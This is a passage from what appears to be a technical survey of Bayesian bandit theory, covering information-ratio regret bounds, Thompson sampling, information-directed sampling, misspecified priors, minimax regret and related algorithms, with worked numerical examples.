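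The product arises from applying a single bound on the information ratio to every round. That bound grows with the variance of the rewards under the agent's predictions, which includes the agent's uncertainty about $\theta$. This uncertainty is large at first but soon falls to the level of the noise, so a bound that covers the early rounds is looser than necessary in later ones. The entropy bound was loose in the two-arm example for the same reason.

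Zhu and colleagues avoid it by not using the ratio at all. Because the sampled $\hat\theta_t$ and the true $\theta$ have the same distribution given the history, the expected regret of a round equals the expected value of $(\hat\theta_t - \theta)^\top A_t$. With high probability, this is at most a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$ (up to logarithms) times the posterior standard deviation of the chosen action's mean reward. It remains to add up these standard deviations, and the proof treats two kinds of round differently:

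- If the standard deviation exceeds $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, a single observation shrinks the posterior considerably. The standard deviations in all such rounds add up to at most a constant times $r\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0^{1/2})$, however long the agent continues. This produces the burn-in.
- In the other rounds, the squared standard deviation is at most a constant times $\sigma^2$ times the information gained about $\theta$. The total information grows like $d \ln T$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the term in $\sqrt{T}$.

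In general, no policy can avoid the burn-in. If the prior has the same variance in every direction and the agent can choose any vector of length $r$, every policy has regret of at least a constant times $d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}$ once $T \ge d$. Each observation concerns only one direction, so the agent needs about $d$ rounds to learn roughly where $\theta$ lies. For some very uneven priors, the upper and lower bounds on the burn-in do not match.

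### When the best action drifts

If the environment keeps changing, the agent never finishes learning, and the total entropy of the best actions grows with $T$. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, replace $H(A^*)$ by an entropy rate,

$$\overline H_T = \frac{H(A^*_1, \dots, A^*_T)}{T},$$

where $A^*_t$ is the best action in round $t$. They assume that the agent knows the probabilities by which the environment changes and cannot influence the changes. Thompson sampling then draws from the posterior for the current state of the environment, which gives less and less weight to old observations. The information gained about the whole sequence of best actions is at most $T\,\overline H_T$, so the usual proof gives

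$$\frac{\mathrm{BayesReg}(T)}{T} \le \sqrt{\overline\Gamma\; \overline H_T}.$$

If the best action never changes, $\overline H_T = H(A^*)/T$ and the bound reduces to the original one. Otherwise regret generally grows linearly in $T$, and the entropy rate limits the regret per round.

In the two-arm example with success rates 0.7 and 0.3, suppose the arms swap rates with probability 1/1000 before each round. The entropy rate is then about 0.0079 nats per round, and with $\overline\Gamma = 1/2$ the average loss over a long horizon is at most about 0.063 per round, compared with 0.2 for pulling arms at random. If the arms swap more often than about once in 65 rounds, the bound exceeds 0.2, so it no longer guarantees that Thompson sampling does better than random pulling.

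Changes in rewards matter only when they change which action is best. Min and Russo simulate two arms whose rewards share fast fluctuations, with slower fluctuations specific to each arm. In one run of 1,000 rounds, the best arm changed five times. The regret of Thompson sampling depended on the speed of the separate fluctuations and hardly at all on the speed of the shared ones. Similarly, if a news site has 25 article slots and articles last $\tau$ rounds on average, some article changes about every $\tau/25$ rounds, but the slot with the best article changes only about every $0.54\,\tau$ rounds, because most new articles are not the best.

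Min and Russo also prove a lower bound in terms of the entropy rate for one family of problems, so some dependence on it is unavoidable for that family. When the best action changes too quickly to follow, they compare the agent with a good enough sequence of actions that changes more slowly. The regret bound then depends on the entropy rate of that sequence and on the reward the agent loses by following it instead of the best one.

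## Where Thompson sampling explores badly, and information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling takes an action only if that action is optimal under some hypothesis with positive posterior probability. This keeps the agent away from arms that are almost certainly bad, but it also rules out actions whose only value is the information they reveal. For example, a blood test doesn't treat an illness, so it is never the best action under any hypothesis about the illness, and Thompson sampling would never choose it. It also wouldn't pay an advisor to act for a round if, under each hypothesis, some other action were better.

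### The cost of never testing

In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy describe a problem with actions numbered 0 to $K$. One of actions 1 to $K$, chosen uniformly at random, gives a reward of 1, and the rest of these give 0. Action 0 gives $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good action. This is at most 1/2, so action 0 is never optimal and Thompson sampling never takes it, even though taking it once would reveal $\theta$. Instead, Thompson sampling tries the other actions one by one, and each failure rules out only one action. With $K = 1{,}000$, it loses about 500 units of reward on average before it finds the good action, whereas an agent that starts with action 0 loses less than 1.

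A sparse linear problem has the same difficulty in a more natural form. Exactly one of $d$ features matters, and the agent does not know which. In each round it picks a set of $k$ features, for any $k$ it likes, and receives a reward of $1/k$ if the set contains the relevant feature and 0 otherwise. Under any hypothesis, the best action is to pick only the relevant feature, so Thompson sampling tests one feature at a time and may need $d$ rounds. An agent that picks half of the remaining candidates each time finds the feature by binary search in $\log_2 d$ rounds. With 1,024 features, binary search takes 10 rounds instead of up to 1,024, and the expected regret is about 9 instead of 512.

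Online shops face a similar problem when they choose which products to display. Suppose there are 100 types of customer, each product suits one type, and a page has ten slots. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill the page with products for that type. Thompson sampling therefore always shows ten products for a single type, and may need about 100 pages to find the right one. Showing products for ten different types on each page would find it in at most ten pages, provided customers reliably choose a product that suits them.

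None of these tests requires the agent to give up expected reward. With $K = 1{,}000$, action 0 has an expected reward of about 0.0037, compared with 0.001 for any other action, so even a greedy agent would take it. In the sparse problem, testing half of the candidates together has the same expected reward as testing one. Thompson sampling does badly here because it never chooses these tests, regardless of how much reward they would sacrifice. When a test does lower expected reward, the agent needs a way to decide whether the information is worth the loss.

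### Minimising the information ratio

Let $r_t(a)$ be the expected regret of action $a$ under the agent's current beliefs, and $g_t(a)$ the information that its outcome would give about $A^*$. Information-directed sampling (IDS) chooses the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that minimise the information ratio,

$$\pi_t \in \arg\min_\pi \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\, r_t(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\, g_t(a)},$$

and then draws an action from them. The ratio counts as infinite if the regret is positive and the information is zero.

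The rule has to randomise. A rule that always takes the same action at the same posterior has linear regret under some prior in the earlier problem, where action 1 is known to pay 1/2 on average and action 2 pays either 3/4 or 1/4. If such a rule takes action 1 at some posterior, the posterior doesn't change, so it takes action 1 forever. If it never takes action 1, it keeps taking action 2 however strong the evidence that action 2 is worse.

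IDS never needs to randomise between more than two actions. Each action corresponds to a point with its regret $r$ on the horizontal axis and its information gain $g$ on the vertical axis. The agent can reach any point in the convex hull of these points by mixing actions. A mixture has a ratio $r^2/g$ of at most $c$ if it lies on or above the parabola $g = r^2/c$. As $c$ falls, the parabola becomes steeper, until the region above it only just touches the hull. The point of contact lies on an edge or at a corner of the hull, so a mixture of at most two actions reaches it.

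The agent can therefore search over pairs. If action $b$ has both higher regret and higher information gain than action $a$, setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives the best probability for $b$,

$$q = \frac{r_a}{r_b - r_a} - \frac{2 g_a}{g_b - g_a},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. When $a$ reveals nothing, the second term vanishes. The agent then takes the test $b$ for certain if its expected regret is at most twice that of $a$, and with probability 1/4 if it is five times as large. The amount of information in the test does not affect this choice. It matters only when the agent compares one informative action with another.

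Russo and Van Roy also add to the sparse problem a safe action that always pays 1/2. The safe action has a regret of 1/2 per round, while testing half of the features has a regret of just under 1. Because that is less than twice the safe action's regret, IDS ignores the safe action and continues with binary search. A greedy agent would take the safe action forever if there were more than two candidates, losing 1/2 in every round.

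### Why the entropy bound carries over

IDS chooses action probabilities to minimise the information ratio, and it could choose the same probabilities as Thompson sampling, so at any given posterior its ratio is no higher than Thompson sampling's. The two rules collect different data and so reach different posteriors, but the upper bounds on Thompson sampling's ratio hold at every posterior and therefore also apply to IDS. The regret bounds that follow from them apply to IDS too, because the entropy bound holds for any policy.

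This argument compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that IDS has lower regret in every problem. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) likewise says that Thompson sampling and IDS have the same worst-case bound, but that IDS can do much better in certain problems. The sparse problem with 1,024 features is one example. In its first round, the ratio is about 129 for Thompson sampling and 1.44 for IDS, while the general limit for linear rewards is 512.

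*Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) studies sparse problems using a version of the rule with optimistic estimates of regret. It proves that if $s$ features matter, the cube of the estimated regret, divided by the information gain, is at most $27s/C_{\min}$, where $C_{\min}$ measures how well the available actions explore all the features. This limit does not grow with $d$. Because the regret is cubed, summing over rounds in the usual way gives a regret bound that grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, so it is mainly useful when there are many features and comparatively few rounds.

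### A round worked by hand

*Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) describes a small problem in which the environment is in either a common mode or a rare mode. A default action gives a reward of 1 in both modes. A specialist action gives 0.2 in the common mode and 2 in the rare one. A probe gives 0.85 in the common mode and 1.85 in the rare one, always 0.15 less than the best action. The specialist action and the probe both reveal the mode, but the default action does not.

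Suppose the rare mode has probability 0.1. The default action loses 1 only in the rare mode, so its expected regret is 0.1. The specialist action loses 0.8 in the common mode, so its expected regret is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Learning the mode removes all 0.325 nats of entropy.

| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action | 0.10 | 0 | infinite |
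| Specialist action | 0.72 | 0.325 | 1.59 |
| Probe | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling (default 90%, specialist 10%) | 0.162 | 0.0325 | 0.81 |

The probe's regret is less than twice that of the default action, so IDS takes the probe with probability 1. Its regret is 0.15 in that round and zero afterwards. Thompson sampling never takes the probe, and learns the mode only when it draws the rare one and takes the specialist action. In the common mode, that action has a regret of 0.8. In the rare mode, the agent first takes the default action nine times on average, with a regret of 1 each time. Thompson sampling's total expected regret is therefore $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.62$, almost eleven times that of IDS. A greedy agent takes the default action forever, with an average regret of 0.1 per round.

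If the rare mode has probability 0.01, the probe incurs fifteen times as much regret as the default action, and IDS takes it with a probability of only $0.01/0.14 \approx 0.07$ in each round. A low probability is sensible because the probe is worthwhile only if more than 15 rounds remain. But this probability does not depend on how many rounds remain, so IDS would still probe with probability 0.07 in the last round. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) addresses this with a measure of information that depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. The measure becomes mutual information as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the rule becomes greedy as $\gamma$ approaches 0.

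### Simulations in standard problems

Russo and Van Roy tested IDS in problems where Thompson sampling already works well. The Bernoulli problem had ten independent arms with uniform priors and ran for 1,000 rounds. The Gaussian problem had ten arms, with standard normal priors on their means and noise of variance 1. The linear problem had 30 actions, each with five random features. The comparison included Bayes UCB, which takes the action whose posterior has the highest upper quantile, using a quantile level that rises over time. The table gives averages over 2,000 trials, though the paper's text says 1,000 for the Bernoulli problem. In the Gaussian and linear problems, IDS used an approximate measure of information based on variances.

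| Problem | Measure | IDS | Thompson sampling | Bayes UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Mean regret | 18.0 | 28.1 | 22.8 |
| | 95th percentile | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.0 |
| Gaussian | Mean regret | 58.4 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| | 95th percentile | 158.1 | 126.5 | 116.7 |
| Linear | Mean regret | 29.2 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| | 95th percentile | 67.5 | 67.5 | 58.4 |

IDS reduced mean regret by 15 to 36 per cent compared with Thompson sampling, even in the problems with independent arms, where playing one arm gives no information about the others. But its bad runs were no better than Thompson sampling's, and in the Gaussian problem they were clearly worse. Some competitors also matched its mean regret. In the Gaussian problem, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that Russo and Van Roy had tuned for that problem had a mean regret of 53.8, and a version of the knowledge-gradient rule that was given the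 horizon had 50.3.

### The price of estimating information

Thompson sampling needs one draw from the posterior and one optimisation. IDS computes how the predicted reward of every action would change if each of the others were optimal, which takes about $K^2$ numerical integrals for $K$ Bernoulli arms. With ten arms, an IDS decision took 0.011 seconds, about 440 times as long as with Thompson sampling. With 70 arms, it took 0.19 seconds, about 6,600 times as long.

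The variance-based version replaces $g_t(a)$ by

$$v_t(a) = \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}_t[R_{t,a} \mid A^*]\big),$$

which measures how much the expected reward of $a$ depends on which action is optimal. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives $g_t(a) \ge 2 v_t(a)$, so an action with a high $v_t(a)$ must be informative. Minimising squared regret over $v_t$ keeps the limits of $K/2$ for unrelated actions and $d/2$ for linear rewards. In the Bernoulli problem this version had almost the same regret, 18.1, and saved hardly any time. It helps more in linear problems, where the agent can estimate $v_t$ from posterior samples with simple matrix operations. With 100 actions and 30 features, a decision still took 0.08 seconds, about 700 times as long as with Thompson sampling.

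### Learning online after offline data

Many systems start from a fixed dataset and then continue to learn by acting. The dataset often leaves the agent nearly sure of one hypothesis, with a small probability on another that matters a great deal. In the two-mode problem, Chen proves that if the rare mode has probability $p$ and there are at least $1/p$ rounds, Thompson sampling has expected regret of at least $1.8\,(1-p)(1 - 1/e)$. For $p = 0.1$ this bound is 1.02, compared with 0.15 for IDS.

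In Chen's simulation of this problem, larger offline datasets made the rare mode less probable. IDS had a regret of 0.15 over 500 rounds with every dataset, while Thompson sampling had between 1.06 and 1.79. A greedy agent did as well as IDS with up to 300 offline samples, because the rare mode was still probable enough for the probe to have the highest expected reward. With 1,000 samples, that probability fell to 0.0066 and the greedy agent's regret rose to 3.31. Chen's version of IDS compares single actions rather than mixtures of actions, so it always probes at once. The original rule would probe in about 5 per cent of rounds and have a total regret of about 0.29.

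Chen also proves a regret bound for IDS in decision processes with known transitions and unknown linear rewards. The entropy in the usual bound gives way to the information that online data can still provide after the offline data. With $N$ offline samples, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and $d$ features, the bound is of order

$$H d\, \min\!\Big\{\sqrt{T},\; T\sqrt{C/N}\Big\},$$

up to logarithms. The coefficient $C$ is small when the dataset covers the situations that IDS goes on to visit. The offline data therefore improves the rate only when $N$ is larger than about $C\,T$, and $C$ depends on the algorithm's own later behaviour.

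The other experiments are less clear-cut. In a contextual bandit with a biased dataset, Chen added 0.5 to the information gain in the denominator, which makes the rule greedier when information is scarce. With 20 offline samples, its regret was 3.57, compared with 10.64 for Thompson sampling. With 100 samples, it was 0.64, worse than Thompson sampling's 0.45. Chen also built a version for simulated robots that estimates regret and information from the disagreement among several neural networks. Over six tasks with three runs each, its scores added up to 648.9, compared with 633.2 for the best earlier method, which is based on probability matching. Its lead on one task was larger than this total difference, so its combined score on the other five was lower.

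### Causal bandits

In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026) study actions that intervene in a system of causes and effects. The agent knows which variables influence which, but not how strongly, and there are no hidden common causes. Suppose a patient's age affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The agent can give the treatment, withhold it, or leave the choice to the usual process and observe. All three actions provide data about the same underlying probabilities, so data from each can improve predictions about the others.

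If patients rarely go without treatment, withholding it may reveal more about which action is best than observing does. Observation shows how the whole system behaves, but in this case it provides little information about what happens without treatment. IDS can make this distinction because it measures information about the optimal action rather than about the whole system.

Elahi and colleagues extend the entropy bound to both algorithms by replacing $H(A^*)$ with the entropy of the best policy. In the treatment example, uniform priors on the unknown probabilities make observing optimal with probability 0.08 and each of the other two actions optimal with probability 0.46. The entropy is therefore 0.917 nats instead of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, which lowers the bound by about 9 per cent. The bound still uses the general limit of half the number of actions, so it does not account for what the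 actions reveal about one another.

For IDS, this bound assumes exact values of regret and information gain, but the agent has to estimate them from posterior samples. A second bound adds a term for the estimation error, but it can be infinite when the information gain is close to zero. With the 1,000 samples per round that Elahi and colleagues used, the error in the information gain is only guaranteed to be at most 1.39 nats for three actions and 3.82 for nine. A binary reward cannot carry more than 0.69 nats, so at these settings the guarantee may not rule out any possible value of the information gain.

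The algorithm nevertheless worked well in their simulations, which used the estimates directly. They ran 500 trials on each of three artificial systems, with three, four and nine actions and 2,000 to 5,000 rounds. IDS had the lowest regret, followed by Thompson sampling with the same causal model, and both beat methods that learned about each action separately. Each task used one fixed set of probabilities, so the ranking may not hold for other systems with the same causal structure.

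## Wrong priors and worst-case guarantees

The entropy bound limits regret averaged over the agent's prior, assuming the true hypothesis is drawn from that prior. It therefore leaves open how much the agent loses under a particular hypothesis or when its prior is wrong.

Regret is never negative, so one hypothesis cannot contribute more than the whole average:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T, \pi \mid \theta) \le \frac{\mathrm{BayesReg}(T, \pi)}{p(\theta)}.$$

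With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, regret under any one of them is at most $N$ times the average. This guarantee is weak when $N$ is large. For two arms and 1,000 hypotheses, the entropy bound on average regret can be as large as $\sqrt{T \ln 2}$. The bound for a single hypothesis is then $1{,}000\sqrt{T \ln 2}$, which exceeds the trivial limit of $T$ until about round 693,000. But very high regret is rare, because hypotheses with more than ten times the average regret hold at most a tenth of the prior weight.

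*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-arm problem that shows the factor is nearly attainable. Arm 1 pays 1/2 on average under every hypothesis. Arm 2 always pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and the agent's prior probability that it is good is 0.001. Arm 1 reveals nothing about arm 2, so Thompson sampling tries arm 2 with probability 0.001 in each round until it has tried it once. Over 1,000 rounds, the Bayesian regret is 0.63, but the regret if arm 2 is good is 316, about 500 times as much.

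### A true hypothesis with little prior weight

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows how regret depends on the prior probability $p$ of the true hypothesis when there are two actions and two hypotheses. Worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small and $\sqrt{(1-p)\,T}$ when $p$ is close to 1. A prior of 99 to 1 therefore gives worst-case regret of order $0.1\sqrt{T}$ if the favoured hypothesis is true and $10\sqrt{T}$ if the other is true. The upper bounds require that no outcome is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

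The hard case for small $p$ is a noisy version of the example. Arm 2 succeeds half the time under both hypotheses. Arm 1 succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ under the true hypothesis and $\tfrac12 - \Delta$ under the false one, where $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{8pT}$. Only pulls of arm 1 are informative, and the agent at first pulls it in a fraction $p$ of rounds. Each pull shifts the log-odds towards the truth by about $8\Delta^2$ on average, so the shift per round is about $8\Delta^2 p = 1/T$. The agent thus needs roughly $T$ rounds to gain one nat of evidence, and it incurs regret $\Delta$ in most of them, for a total of order $\sqrt{T/p}$.

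Liu and Li's proof of the upper bounds uses a property of Bayes' rule. If $\theta^*$ is the truth and $p_t(\theta^*)$ its posterior probability, the expected value of $1/p_t(\theta^*)$ never changes. After action $a$ and outcome $y$,

$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}(\theta^*)} = \frac{\sum_\theta p_t(\theta)\, q_\theta(y \mid a)}{p_t(\theta^*)\, q_{\theta^*}(y \mid a)}.$$

Averaging over $y$ under the truth cancels $q_{\theta^*}(y \mid a)$, and the remaining sum over outcomes equals 1. By a standard inequality for such processes, the posterior probability of the truth falls to a tenth of its prior value or lower with probability at most 1/10. The agent is therefore unlikely to become much less confident in the truth than it was at the start, but it may take a very long time to learn it.

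For two hypotheses, the entropy shrinks with $p$, so dividing the entropy bound by $p$ already gives $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)\,T/p}$. Liu and Li's improvement only removes the logarithm. With more hypotheses, the same division gives about $\sqrt{T}/p$, but Liu and Li conjecture that $\sqrt{T/p}$ is correct there too.

These results are consistent with Agrawal and Goyal's worst-case bound. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that standard worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling rely on diffuse priors, under which the agent explores every arm enough. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) found in simulations that regret grew at the same rate under Gaussian, t, exponential and beta priors. Those simulations varied the shape of the prior, whereas regret is high in Liu and Li's problem because the prior puts little weight on the true model.

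### How much reward a wrong prior costs

Suppose that the true hypothesis is a draw from a prior $P$ but the agent uses another prior $P'$. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If the arms' mean rewards never differ by more than 1, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling with $P'$ earns within

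$$2\,T^2 \epsilon$$

of what it would earn with $P$. The bound holds for any pair of priors and any number of actions.

The proof compares two agents, one with each prior. If their random draws are coupled as closely as possible, then given the same history, the probability that they choose differently is at most the distance between their posteriors. Bayes' rule can magnify a small difference between priors after an unusual history, but the distance between the posteriors, averaged over histories, is at most $2\epsilon$. The probability that the agents choose differently at some point in $T$ rounds is therefore at most $2T\epsilon$. If they do, the resulting loss in reward is at most 1 per round for $T$ rounds.

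The factor $T^2$ is unavoidable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem with many ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of almost 1 while the others give almost 0. An extra arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise its reward is very small, but the exact amount identifies the good ordinary arm. An agent with the correct prior tries the extra arm with probability $\epsilon$ in each round because it might be the best, and usually learns which ordinary arm is good instead. An agent whose prior rules out this possibility never tries the extra arm. Finding the good arm in round $t$ adds about $T - t$ to the total reward, so the wrong prior lowers the expected total by about $\epsilon T^2/2$. As in the problems where Thompson sampling fails to test, the extra arm is valuable for its information.

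The guarantee improves on the trivial limit of $T$ only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2T)$, or 0.0005 for 1,000 rounds, so long horizons require a very accurate prior. The guarantee suits short tasks that recur many times, such as recommending articles to a succession of new visitors, where the agent can estimate the prior from earlier tasks. For Bernoulli arms with beta priors, estimating the prior to within $\epsilon$ takes at most order $K^2 \ln K/\epsilon^2$ tasks. To keep the reward lost to the wrong prior below 1 unit per task, this guarantee would require order $K^2 T^4 \ln K$ tasks. In a simulation with six correlated Gaussian arms and ten rounds per task, an agent that estimated both means and correlations performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior after 5,000 exploratory tasks. The performance of an agent that assumed independent arms levelled off much lower.

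### When no hypothesis is true

If the prior assigns zero probability to the true success rates, the agent may never recover. For example, an agent may be certain that one arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but not know which is which. If the real rates are 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2, both arms mostly fail, and the agent treats each failure as evidence that the other arm is better. If each outcome counts as one vote, a pull of arm 1 moves the tally 0.2 votes towards arm 2 on average, while a pull of arm 2 moves it 0.4 votes towards arm 1. These movements must balance in the long run, so the agent pulls the worse arm in a third of all rounds.

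If the real rates are 0.7 and 0.6, playing either arm tends to produce evidence in that arm's favour. Starting from even odds, the agent settles on the worse arm in about 29 per cent of runs and then loses 0.1 in almost every round. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling with two arms and two false models. It calls this pattern self-confirming, and calls the opposite pattern, in which each arm's results count against that arm, self-defeating.

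### The minimax route

As in the results on convex losses, a bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior implies that some algorithm attains the bound in the worst case, though not necessarily the algorithm analysed. The minimax theorem behind this is

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \mathrm{Reg}(T, \pi \mid \theta) = \max_p \min_\pi \mathrm{BayesReg}_p(T, \pi).$$

On the left side of the equality, the agent commits to a policy and then faces the worst hypothesis, while on the right it chooses a policy knowing the prior, which is the least favourable one. Min and Russo derive the equality from von Neumann's theorem for two-player zero-sum games when the number of possible outcomes is finite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves a version for adversaries who fix an arbitrary sequence of losses in advance, which requires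 only that the set of actions be finite.

In the example with a good or bad arm 2, the best worst-case policy tries arm 2 in the first round with probability $T/(T+1)$ and otherwise never tries it. If arm 2 is bad, trying it once loses 1/2, so the expected loss is $T/(2T+2)$. If arm 2 is good, the agent loses $T/2$ with probability $1/(T+1)$, so the expected loss is the same. The least favourable prior gives the good case probability $1/(T+1)$, at which testing and not testing have the same expected loss. The minimax regret and the optimal Bayesian regret under this prior therefore both equal $T/(2T+2)$, just under 1/2.

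For 1,000 rounds, this least favourable prior is almost exactly the prior of 0.001 in the example. With this prior, Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of 0.63, close to the optimum of 0.50, but its worst-case regret is 316. So even near-optimal Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior does not guarantee low worst-case regret. Bubeck and Liu's bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$ holds in the worst case for some algorithm, but the theorem does not identify which one.

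### Mirror descent as a constructive alternative

Mirror descent supplies the missing algorithm in many cases. The agent keeps a vector $x_t$ of action probabilities and draws its action from it. It then estimates the losses of all actions by a vector $\hat\ell_t$, typically by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action and setting the other entries to zero. The next vector minimises

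$$\eta\, \langle x, \hat\ell_t \rangle + D_F(x, x_t),$$

where $D_F$ is a divergence derived from a convex function $F$, and the learning rate $\eta$ controls how far the agent moves. No prior enters. With a well-chosen $\eta$, worst-case regret is at most $\sqrt{2\, \mathrm{diam}\cdot \mathrm{stab}\cdot T}$, where the diameter is the range of $F$ over all probability vectors and the stability term limits the cost of moving in response to noisy estimates.

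This bound has the same form as the entropy bound, with the diameter in place of the entropy and twice the stability in place of the information ratio. *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* proves that if the stability of a mirror-descent algorithm is bounded, then a Bayesian agent that samples actions in the same way, but updates by Bayes' rule, has an information ratio of at most twice that bound when both use the same $F$. For ordinary bandits, this Bayesian agent uses Thompson sampling.

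That direction turns worst-case results into Bayesian ones, which are weaker. In *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, Lattimore and György (2020) proved the more useful converse, that a bound on the information ratio for all priors yields an explicit mirror-descent policy with the same regret bound against an adversary as in the Bayesian setting. In general, the policy must solve a convex optimisation problem in every round, and the problem may be infinite-dimensional. For $K$-armed bandits, however, they obtained an efficient algorithm with worst-case regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT}$, a bound that Lattimore and Szepesvári had proved without giving an algorithm.

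### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, built worst-case guarantees on a quantity similar to the information ratio. Let $\hat q(y \mid a)$ be the agent's current prediction of the outcomes of each action. The decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma = \max_{\hat q}\, \min_\pi\, \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\mu_\theta(a^*_\theta) - \mu_\theta(a) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(q_\theta(\cdot \mid a),\, \hat q(\cdot \mid a)\big)\Big].$$

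The squared Hellinger distance $D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P, Q) = \sum_y (\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)})^2$ measures how badly the prediction fits hypothesis $\theta$. If the coefficient is small, the agent can choose actions so that, under any hypothesis that would give it large regret, its observations would differ detectably from its predictions. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of prediction error relative to regret.

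An agent that plays the minimising probabilities in each round has regret of at most $T\, \mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times its total prediction error. If it predicts by averaging the hypotheses with their posterior weights, the total error under hypothesis $\theta$ is at most $\ln(1/p(\theta))$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T \mid \theta) \le T\, \mathrm{dec}_\gamma + \gamma \ln \frac{1}{p(\theta)}.$$

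For $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the coefficient is at most $K/\gamma$. A suitable $\gamma$ then gives regret of at most $2\sqrt{KT \ln(1/p(\theta))}$. For a hypothesis with prior weight 0.001, $\sqrt{\ln(1/p(\theta))}$ is 2.6, while the factor $\sqrt{1/p(\theta)}$ in Liu and Li's lower bound for Thompson sampling is 32. The agent must set $\gamma$ in advance for the smallest prior weight the guarantee should cover, and it generally loses some of the benefit of a confident and correct prior.

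A bound on the information ratio also bounds the difference between regret and a multiple of the information gain. If $r_t^2 \le \overline\Gamma g_t$, then $r_t - \gamma g_t \le \overline\Gamma/(4\gamma)$ for every $\gamma > 0$. But the ratio averages over the posterior, whereas the decision-estimation coefficient takes the worst hypothesis. The coefficient also measures information about the whole hypothesis, so its regret bound contains $\ln(1/p(\theta))$ and cannot use a small $H(A^*)$ in the same way. But Foster and colleagues use a version of the coefficient, restricted to hypotheses close to the prediction, to prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every algorithm. A large information ratio for Thompson sampling gives no such lower bound, since another policy may do better.

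### Feel-good Thompson sampling

Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, changed the posterior and kept the sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis with probability proportional to

$$p(\theta)\, \exp\!\Big(-\eta \sum_{s<t} \big(\mu_\theta(A_s) - R_s\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{s<t} \mu_\theta(a^*_\theta)\Big),$$

where $R_s$ is the reward received in round $s$. The first sum penalises hypotheses that predicted past rewards badly. The second, the feel-good term, favours hypotheses under which the best action pays well. With contexts, each round's term uses the best action for that context. If the agent neglects a promising action, the data cannot refute the hypothesis that recommends it, and the feel-good term keeps raising its weight until the agent tries it.

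In the example, the best arm gives a reward of 1 if arm 2 is good and 1/2 otherwise, so the term multiplies the odds on the good case by $e^{\lambda/2}$ in every round. With $\eta = 1/4$, $\lambda = 0.083$ and 1,000 rounds, the regret when arm 2 is good falls from 316 to roughly 60. When arm 2 is bad, the regret rises from 0.3 to roughly 70, because the term keeps raising the odds on the good case and the agent returns to arm 2 in about a sixth of the later rounds. Both regrets are far above the 1/2 that is achievable in this noiseless problem.

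The method is more competitive when rewards are noisy. Zhang proves a worst-case regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT \ln N}$ for $K$ actions and $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, which matches the minimax lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Beliefs chosen by the algorithm

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, dispense with a fixed prior. Their agent keeps a distribution $q_t$ over which action is best. In each round it chooses a new joint belief $\nu$ about the environment and the best action, by maximising

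$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[R_{A^*} - R_{A}\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[I_\nu\big(A^*; (A, Y)\big) + D\big(\nu(A^*) \,\|\, q_t\big)\Big], \qquad A \sim q_t.$$

The chosen belief $\nu$ makes regret high and information scarce, while staying close to $q_t$. The agent draws its action from $q_t$, applies Bayes' rule to $\nu$, and takes the resulting posterior over the best action as $q_{t+1}$. This is a form of posterior sampling with an unfavourable prior chosen for each round.

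If $q_1$ is uniform over $K$ actions, worst-case regret is at most $\ln K/\eta$ plus the sum of the maximised values. For bandits, each value is at most of order $\eta K$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT \ln K}$ even against an adversary. The algorithm must optimise over beliefs in every round, and Xu and Zeevi simplify this step for particular problems.

### Lower bounds from limited information

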